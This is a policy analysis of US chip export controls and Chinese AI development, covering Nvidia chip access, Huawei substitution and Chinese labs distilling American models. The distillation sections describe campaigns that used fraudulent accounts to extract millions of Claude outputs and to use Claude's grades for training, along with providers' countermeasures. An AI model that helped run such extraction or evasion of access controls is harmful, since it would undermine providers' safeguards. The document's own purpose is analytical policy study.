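To train Kimi K3, Moonshot relied heavily on Nvidia chips that the controls did not yet keep from it. K3's success therefore shows what a good Chinese laboratory could do under leaky controls. It is often cited as proof that chip controls don't work, but we can't infer from it what the same laboratory would have done under tight ones.

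### After the November rule

Chip suppliers reacted before most developers did. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing reported that Nvidia was already requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. Nvidia has since told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean news report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Nanos and colleagues add that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have frozen loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the firm's tally of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule as $12.58 billion. Some of that business probably had no connection to China, because the rule requires a licence for shipments to five countries regardless of the customer.

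The reports about developers vary in quality:

| Who | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia | The Information, relayed by Parekh, who names no source at the company |
| Tencent | Next model will be late | Company statement |
| Alibaba | Slower growth in cloud business until 2028 | Company statement |
| MiniMax | Compute was the main limit on its M4 model | Its founder, speaking in public |
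| Researcher at a leading Chinese technology firm | Thinking of leaving AI training, along with many colleagues | One unnamed person, quoted by The Information and relayed by Parekh |

The Moonshot report would be the strongest evidence if it is accurate. Moonshot had recently raised billions of dollars and, according to Yang, had more money than it could spend on compute, so it is unlikely to have dropped a $150 million deal for lack of money. But the report is second-hand, and the statements from Tencent and Alibaba are easier to rely on because investors can hold both companies to them.

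MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100 at a company event on 6 December and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, in the state-run Global Times). The November rule can hardly have caused this shortage, because it had been in force for less than three weeks and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Yan also had a reason to lower expectations for M4, since he promised a stronger version soon.

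MiniMax's response to the shortage is more informative than the score. Its engineers redesigned the model so that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters each calculation, and moved some of the work onto solid-state drives. Yan says the system became 55 times more efficient in two months. It is unclear what that figure measures, but MiniMax spent scarce engineering time on saving compute, which a company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to do.

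The unnamed researcher's remark is weak evidence about how many people will leave. If many did, the controls would start to deprive Chinese firms of staff as well as chips, and firms can't quickly replace an experienced training team, even with money. Parekh warns against assuming that the gloomy outlook will hold, because Chinese laboratories have often responded to scarcity by becoming more efficient.

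### Firms that stopped training

If the controls had made frontier training unprofitable, we would expect some developers to have given it up, and at least one did. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Beijing start-up 01.AI, said in early 2025 that the company would no longer train the largest models, and it began building business products on DeepSeek's models instead. Baichuan, another well-funded start-up, narrowed its work to medicine around the same time. It kept training models, but it built its medical model, Baichuan-M2, from one of Alibaba's free Qwen models.

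Expensive chips probably contributed to both decisions, since start-ups couldn't spread the cost over a large cloud business as Alibaba could. But DeepSeek faced the same controls and kept training its own models. Free models also gave start-ups a good reason to stop, whatever chips cost. Once they could download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's model, training their own made sense only if the result was better or did something different. The 2024 price war had also cut what an average model could earn.

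Export controls did not limit American start-ups' access to chips, but in 2024 Inflection AI and Adept both stopped competing to build leading general-purpose models, and much of their staff left for Microsoft and Amazon. Small developers were dropping out in both countries as training became more expensive and the strongest competitors pulled ahead. The controls may have hastened 01.AI's decision, but it could easily have made a similar one without them.

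The developers nearest the frontier were all still training models in 2026, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance. The firms that have stopped so far were in the middle of the market, where the rewards for a model were already small.

### How much compute does one model need?

Sun believes the controls can't force the leading developers out, and bases this on Lennart Heim's observation that training one competitive model takes only a small share of a country's compute.

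The arithmetic supports Heim. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and each H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum for this kind of work. If the run lasts 90 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million ÷ 90 ≈ 32,000 chips

That is just over 1 percent of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. A run ten times larger would still need only about 11 percent.

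But a frontier developer uses only a small part of its compute for the final training run. It also needs compute for experiments, including those that fail, and for serving customers. Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. Half of OpenAI's year-end total is about 850,000 H100-equivalents. To match that for research and training alone, a Chinese firm would need 30 percent of all the compute available to China.

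No Chinese firm has anything like that share, because the country's compute belongs to many companies that have their own uses for it. Alibaba, for example, has no obvious reason to give its chips to Moonshot. Beijing could try to concentrate the country's chips in one laboratory, but it would have to take them from other firms it also wants to succeed.

Heim's observation therefore explains well how strong Chinese models can appear under the controls. It gives weaker support to Sun's conclusion, because a firm can have enough chips to train a model but too few to develop its successor or serve the model to customers. The more that progress depends on running many experiments, the more the national total of chips matters.

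### Choices and payoffs

The controls have changed what Chinese developers choose. Firms moved from buying chips legally to smuggling them, then to renting them, and they paid large markups. MiniMax rebuilt its model to save compute, and Moonshot appears to have cancelled a large rental. Nearly all of these choices concern how a firm acquires capability. There is little evidence that the controls led any firm to give up acquiring it, and 01.AI is at best a partial example.

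There is less evidence on payoffs. The controls have raised the cost of training a model, and they also seem to have reduced what the model earns, because a firm short of chips can't serve everyone who would pay. One Huawei card running DeepSeek's models brings in roughly 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to Chi and Xu. At that rate, a firm with enough waiting customers to keep another card busy all year forgoes about a million yuan for each card it can't get. Alibaba's warning about its cloud business may reflect the same problem on a larger scale.

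But Chinese developers still have customers. Z.ai's sales and prices both rose steeply after Washington put it on the Entity List. The controls limit how much firms can earn, but firms still think the revenue is worth pursuing, so they keep looking for the chips that would let them collect it.

The November reports also don't show the increase in reward that Sun's theory predicts. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter rules to give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own advanced chips, but that would not necessarily make a better model worth more to Moonshot.

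## Have the controls moved Chinese demand to domestic chips?

Chinese companies buy many more domestic AI chips than they did before the controls. In 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of the country's AI chip market, and Huawei made about half of those sales, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan gave Congress. But companies can buy domestic chips and still prefer foreign ones. In 2025 and 2026 Washington twice allowed sales of an Nvidia chip it had restricted, and both times Beijing discouraged or blocked most of the purchases.

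### The H20

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to stay below the Biden administration's limits. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025 shook American stock markets, the Commerce Department restricted the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion as a result. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and the company announced that the government had promised to license the chip after all. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) calls these decisions "seesawing".

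In August the administration said it would take 15 percent of the proceeds (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5 percent of the estimate. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. Chinese official guidance and state media had warned against relying on American chips, according to FDD.

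The H20 was a poor test of Chinese demand, though. It was a deliberately limited chip, and the US government had not yet written the 15 percent payment into a regulation, so a buyer couldn't be sure the arrangement would last.

### The H200

The H200 was a much better offer, because no Chinese chip matched it for training. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, with the US government taking 25 percent. The chip is made in Taiwan, so the plan was to send each one through the United States on its way to China and collect the 25 percent as an import tariff. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to allow these sales.

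In the same month, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip. According to the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), no buyer could satisfy both governments, because Washington required the chips to stay inside China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

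Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Regulators wanted each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, as many as 100,000 chips, in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

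By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips equal roughly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China. Beijing was withholding approval to import them despite a severe shortage of computing power.

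Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October but had no plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) suggests that Nvidia no longer wanted to risk angering the US government. With 600,000 chips already waiting for Chinese approval, it also had little commercial reason to send more.

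### What the companies wanted

Beijing refused Nvidia's chips, but Chinese companies kept trying to buy them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for one with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. AsiaOne puts the list price of the order at over $35 billion. By Jordamøn's figures, Huawei expects about a third as much revenue, $12 billion, from all its AI chip customers in 2026. Beijing may yet block that order too, but it suggests that Chinese companies still want American chips.

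The same three companies placed bulk orders for Huawei's Ascend chips in the spring, which pushed up the chips' price by about 20 percent. They seem to be buying every chip they can get. So the controls and Beijing's response have changed what Chinese companies buy much more than what they would choose if neither government intervened.

### Did Washington teach Beijing to refuse?

Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from Washington's reversals not to depend on American chips. The H20 was legal, then restricted, then legal again within about seven months, but a data centre takes years to plan and pay for. Castro (2026) makes a similar argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, and adds that Huawei executives have acknowledged how much American policy helped the company. Castro runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some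 corporate funding.

FDD thinks Beijing needed no such lesson. It points to the 2014 chip fund and "Made in China 2025", and quotes the Chinese five-year plans that began in 2016 and 2021. Both plans promoted domestic chip production, and the later one also promoted chip design tools and key equipment. FDD Action, its advocacy arm, repeated the argument in *Secure Line Readout* (2026). In September 2025 FDD predicted that Beijing would never allow lasting dependence on American technology, even if Washington repealed the controls. The H200 episode supports this prediction. But FDD also expected Chinese firms to stockpile American parts after a repeal, whereas Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

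Beijing had its plans for years before customs officers began turning Nvidia's chips away, so the plans alone cannot explain the import block. Two important things had changed by 2026: Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply, and Huawei's chips had become usable for more AI work.

The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips, and kept the best Dutch lithography machines out of China. Chan says these actions and the later chip controls "sent shockwaves through China's Party-state system" and made self-sufficiency a priority. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made the drive for self-sufficiency more unified and urgent.

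Most plausibly, the controls turned China's long-standing ambition into a rule about what companies may buy. Washington can't reverse this just by lifting the controls. China launched a third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, and Shanghai and other cities have begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. Those commitments would remain, as would customs officials' power to block imports.

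### What company records show

Economists have tried to measure how Chinese companies respond when Washington cuts off a supplier. The difficulty is that the companies might have changed anyway, so researchers compare them with similar companies that escaped the restriction:

effect of the control = change in affected firms − change in comparison firms

Liu and colleagues could make this comparison for the 2007 rule on goods with possible military uses because BIS first listed 77 categories and then dropped 18. They compared companies that had imported the remaining 59 with companies that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign sellers made up only part of the loss.

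Chinese companies that had sold the restricted goods to affected firms filed 361 percent more patent applications related to those goods than before. Their other patent applications did not rise significantly, which suggests that they were responding to the new demand. Their position is the closest historical parallel to Huawei's after Nvidia lost access to China.

The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military usefulness and by how much the United States exported, so the companies that lost access may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their patenting. A patent application also doesn't show that a supplier can make a good product cheaply and in large numbers, which Huawei has to do while the United States restricts the memory and machinery it needs.

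The consequences look worse for companies on the Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 and finds that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, so companies shrank but mostly survived. Some of the measured decline may be business that companies moved to new affiliates, which the records would not show. Z.ai, whose revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year after it was added to the list, is clearly unusual.

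Albertson and colleagues also cite research by Crosignani and others, who found that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones. The effect on innovation is less certain. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being added to the Entity List raised research spending and patent applications among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022, especially those facing intense competition. Hayakawa and Yang, using data from roughly the same years, found no increase in research spending.

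None of these studies isolates the effect of the AI chip controls, but they suggest that a restriction mostly harms the companies that lose a supplier and benefits the Chinese companies that can replace that supplier. In AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot are in the first group. Huawei is in both, since the controls bring it customers but make its chips harder to produce.

### How far substitution has gone

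Chinese chips are now common for inference, the easiest part of AI work to move. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models for its customers on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says that smaller companies can now reuse DeepSeek's work instead of starting from scratch. According to the theory of directed technical change, this kind of spillover could turn a shortage into a lasting advantage for Chinese chips.

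DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's SM100 design, used in Blackwell-generation chips that the US bans from China. DeepSeek may have added this support for users abroad, but it would have had less reason to do so if it had given up on Nvidia.

Post-training on Chinese chips is possible but still unusual. In June a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters. Feng's source was a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success.

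Pre-training is the hardest stage to move to Chinese chips, and reports about it conflict. In mid-June, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them, and Nye and Sun say that Z.ai used 100,000 Huawei chips for GLM-5. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, has trained a model on 8,192 Ascend chips. Whether these examples contradict Shen depends largely on which models count as "top". LongCat 2.0 was popular on OpenRouter, but users there choose models partly by price, so its popularity doesn't establish that it is as capable as Kimi K3.

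The strongest Chinese models still appear to be trained on Nvidia chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The claim about every leading model is probably too broad if GLM-5 counts as one, but Moonshot certainly relied on Nvidia chips abroad for Kimi K3.

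### What limits Huawei

Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips, according to Chan. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei can sell hundreds of thousands of chips and still, by Epoch AI's estimate, produce under 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia.

Chan considers manufacturing the main bottleneck. Printing fine circuits on older lithography machines lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, which raises the price. If 30 percent of the chips on a wafer work instead of 60 percent, each working chip costs twice as much to make. SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made lithography machine of the older type. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype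 of the most advanced type, but commercial use is probably years away.

Memory limits both how many AI chips Huawei can finish and how well they work. According to FDD, the Ascend line's handicaps in 2025 included lower memory bandwidth and weaker connections between chips. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into large systems such as its CloudMatrix 384. These systems can perform well, but they use more electricity than comparable American ones.

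Software is the bottleneck that Chinese companies can most easily remove on their own. For years, developers have written code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that code doesn't automatically run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei made the 950PR more compatible with CUDA, and DeepSeek has now released free working code for the 950 series. These changes don't increase the supply of chips, so they will help most if Chinese factories can produce more.

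### Enough for a competitive model?

Sun's argument depends on Chinese chips being good enough to train competitive models. GLM-5 and LongCat 2.0 suggest that they now are, at least for models a little behind the best.

A rough calculation supports this. If an Ascend 950PR does a third as much useful work as an H100, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the 90-day training run in the earlier example would need about 96,000 Ascend chips instead of 32,000 H100s. That is one-eighth of the number Huawei planned to make in 2026 and close to the 100,000 that Z.ai reportedly used.

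Huawei's output is therefore enough for one competitive training run. Huawei is much less likely to be able to supply half a dozen frontier developers with enough chips for training, experiments and inference at once. Beijing seems to agree, because in July it rationed the H200s for training and told companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. If officials had thought Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough for training, they would have had little reason to make that exception.

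Chinese developers can probably stay in the competition on domestic chips, which is enough to keep Sun's exception from applying. But they would run fewer experiments and release models more slowly than they would like. The controls, and Beijing's refusal to take full advantage of their loosening, therefore still hold these firms back a great deal.

### The case for selling

Brookings argued in August 2025 that Washington should sell China capable chips, though not the best ones, because a shortage gives Huawei a larger market and so justifies more investment in its chips. Once those chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's, Huawei can sell them around the world, helped by its large existing sales of phones and other devices. American sales would interrupt this by leaving Huawei fewer customers. Castro adds that each customer forced off American technology helps fund rivals to that technology.

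The argument depends on Chinese companies being able to buy what they want. The H200 was the kind of chip Brookings recommended selling, but Beijing blocked most of the sales. Castro himself acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxes its rules. By steering inference to Chinese chips, Beijing also protects a large part of Huawei's market from American competition.

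Even without the block, selling more Nvidia chips might not reduce Huawei's sales much at present. The price of Ascend chips rose as orders came in, so Huawei can probably sell all it makes. Additional H200s would mostly go to companies that could not otherwise get chips, which would give China more computing power and lower Huawei's prices somewhat. The best remaining argument for selling is that the expectation of American competition might still make Huawei more cautious about expanding.

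Selling chips to China would have had a better chance of working in 2022, when Nvidia dominated the market and Beijing wasn't blocking its chips. Supporters of selling can also argue that the H200 offer wasn't a fair test, because it came with a 25 percent charge and followed several reversals. A stable offer might get a different response, but it is hard to see how any American president could credibly make one while Congress is preparing to write chip bans into law.

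Brookings also wants to weaken a different incentive from the one Sun describes. More American chips would give China less reason to build its own, but they would also make it cheaper to train models and serve customers, which would raise the payoff from acquiring AI capability. Washington might reasonably accept that tradeoff if it cared most about the future of the chip industry, but the extra chips would not reduce DeepSeek's or Moonshot's desire for a better model.

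### Refusing the better chip

In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser call China's refusal of the H200 chip the clearest sign that the country isn't in an all-out sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. They write that a country trying to maximise its models' capability "at any cost" would take the better chip. Chan also thinks Chinese officials care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first.

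The refusal does show that Beijing will accept weaker models for a while to support its chip industry. It is little evidence of what the companies wanted, since they were paying triple the old price for the same chips. Beijing could also be planning for a long race. It might refuse good chips in 2026 because it cares a great deal about AI, expects Washington to cut off supplies again, and wants more chips of its own in 2030.

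Beijing also gave up less than it seemed to by refusing H200s, because Chinese developers could rent Blackwell chips abroad. It had told companies to use Nvidia chips in their overseas operations, so it was mainly keeping American hardware out of Chinese data centres, and the best laboratories could still train on it elsewhere. The November rule on remote access removes much of that option. If Beijing still leaves most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong after the grace period for existing suppliers ends in February, Graylin and Rosenwasser will have a much stronger case.

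## What happens when access to American model outputs is restricted?

Chinese developers that can't get enough chips can still train on the outputs of American models, which American companies generate on their own chips. From September 2026, those companies policed access to their models much more strictly. The change is a useful test of Sun's argument because a firm that loses a cheap way to get a better model has to find another, wait, or give up.

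### Why it suits a firm short of chips

To teach a model to solve hard problems, developers need worked solutions for it to learn from. They can have the model attempt each problem many times and keep the attempts that succeed, but a weak model mostly fails, and failures use compute too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm needs 10,000 solutions. Its own model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and an American model succeeds half the time:

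10,000 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000,000 attempts

10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 20,000 attempts

The American model needs a fiftieth as many attempts as the Chinese firm's own model, and all of them run in another company's data centre. The Chinese firm pays for the answers and uses its own chips only to train on them.

A former Alibaba engineer described the appeal of training on another model's answers in a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

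Developers can also have the stronger model grade their own model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude's grades as the scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the score each attempt receives.

Reuters warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Anthropic replies that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it as well. Both points are reasonable, because copied answers save the compute a firm would have spent finding them, but the firm still needs a large pre-trained model that can learn from them. A moderate chip shortage should therefore make American outputs more valuable to a Chinese developer, while a severe one should make them less useful. Restricting both chips and model outputs should also hurt more than restricting either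 alone, since each is the obvious fallback for the other.

### The accusations

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. It said that three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

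Anthropic's reported counts grew after February. In June, it told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). By September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to an Alibaba-linked group (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the total for this one company was more than nine times what Anthropic had found for three companies in February.

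In July, a White House official said that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no evidence for the distillation claim and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation (2026), published on 8 September, is more specific. It says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, says that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is consistent with the advisory.

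The advisory also accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory contains at least one error. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek could not have used either to train the version of R1 it released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't undermine the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's account of which American models were used to train which DeepSeek models.

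### How much did it help?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a firm learned. If researchers can substantially improve a model with 1,000 good examples, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have been more useful than MiniMax's 13 million. The agencies nevertheless infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the firms' work.

Properly measuring the effect of the copied data would require training the same model with and without it, then comparing the two versions. Only the Chinese developers could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. The American companies can see what customers asked but not what they did with the answers. These companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute, and Anthropic has long supported export controls.

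Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it and specialists preparing the training material. In one paper from February 2026, researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating groups of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. Meituan also trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so a firm can stop depending on Nvidia and still use American models.

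The documents that Reuters describes mostly concern small models and older teacher models, and they contain only what their authors were willing to make public. They are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but they can't establish how much of Kimi K3 came from Claude.

People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Khawam, who wants sanctions, wrote in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* that the public record didn't yet show how much any particular laboratory relied on distillation.

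tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a more useful way to divide things up. They separate what Chinese developers build from their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, including distilled outputs, smuggled chips and purchased training environments. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A firm that relied mainly on American outputs would soon have little left to copy, whereas one with strong research of its own would catch up. Today's gap in months can't distinguish the two.

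### The Chinese defence

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to one of those officials, the regulators defended it as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

They are right that the technique is standard, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Khawam acknowledges the awkward counterargument that American companies trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without asking its owners.

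Reuters found no government document instructing Chinese companies to distil American models, but Beijing does encourage distillation in general because small models are cheaper to run in factories. That encouragement favors cheap, adequate models more than frontier ones, so it isn't strong evidence for the incentive Sun describes.

Beijing may even have a reason to dislike some of the copying, which reportedly sent Chinese developers' user data to an American company. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, and that some contained sensitive information from large companies and state-affiliated bodies.

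### Khawam's case for penalties

Khawam argued in Just Security that technical defences alone would never stop the campaigns, because a laboratory that succeeds keeps the benefit and one that fails can simply try again. His argument can be written as a condition. A firm will copy an American model if

B − c − pF > the payoff from its next-best route

American companies' defences mainly raise the cost of copying their models' outputs. The security agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which makes the copied outputs less valuable to the firm that takes them. Khawam wants the government to raise the expected penalty (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size), which he considers close to zero.

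Even an unlikely penalty can deter copying if it is large enough. Suppose copying is worth 140 million yuan more to a firm than its next-best route, and sanctions would cost the firm 2 billion yuan. A 7 percent chance of sanctions would cancel the advantage.

Khawam proposes three phases:

1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and refuses almost all licences to supply them.
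2. The president declares a national emergency over the copying of American AI. Washington bars American cloud companies from selling the laboratories computing power for training, sanctions the individuals and middlemen involved, and adds the laboratories to lists that restrict American investment and Pentagon purchases.
3. If the copying continues, the government blocks the laboratories completely and threatens the foreign cloud companies that still serve them.

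Each phase would have stated conditions for relief, such as a commitment to stop that Washington could verify. Khawam wants to move gradually because immediate blocking would end its value as a threat and invite retaliation. He expects Beijing would most likely retaliate by restricting critical minerals, since American AI companies have little business in China to lose. Sanctions would also disrupt foreign companies that have built products on Chinese models.

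Z.ai's case suggests that the first phase would achieve little on its own. According to the advisory, the company distilled billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and a Claude model when it had already been on the Entity List for well over a year. But Washington listed Z.ai for its alleged help to the Chinese military, and never offered to remove the company if it stopped copying. A firm that has already been penalized has less reason to stop, which is why Khawam's conditions for relief matter.

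### What Washington has done

The US government has made many threats over distillation since April 2026, but it appears to have imposed no sanctions for it as of early December. In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House promised to "explore a range of measures" against foreign companies that distil American models. The State Department then reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about distillation. A House committee approved a bill that would require a public list of offenders and let the president choose whether to block them.

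In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Bessent threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 the following month.

Uren thinks targeting particular companies is more promising than trying to shut down the market that supplies them with American outputs, because so many other Chinese customers pay for access too. He doubts that President Trump will risk the wider trade relationship to target those companies. A Chinese firm reading the same news could reasonably conclude that p is still small.

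Even if Washington acted, Sun would expect firms to pursue capability by other means. If sanctions led Moonshot to replace copied answers with its own research, Khawam would have achieved his aim, but Sun could say that Moonshot wanted a better model as much as before. If Moonshot instead copied from another American company, Khawam's policy would have failed.

### The autumn crackdown

On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Tighter defences around that time didn't immediately stop the copying. Two models released in October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

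By late November, safeguards against distillation seemed to be working better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the company told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly to blame, and another source said they had slowed Moonshot too.

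According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot responded by distilling from Google and Meta, whose latest models had become attractive substitutes. This is a particularly simple case of the redirection Sun predicted, since Moonshot changed its supplier but kept its method. It also shows the limits of having each company defend itself separately. American developers had been sharing little information about distillation, partly because they feared breaking antitrust law.

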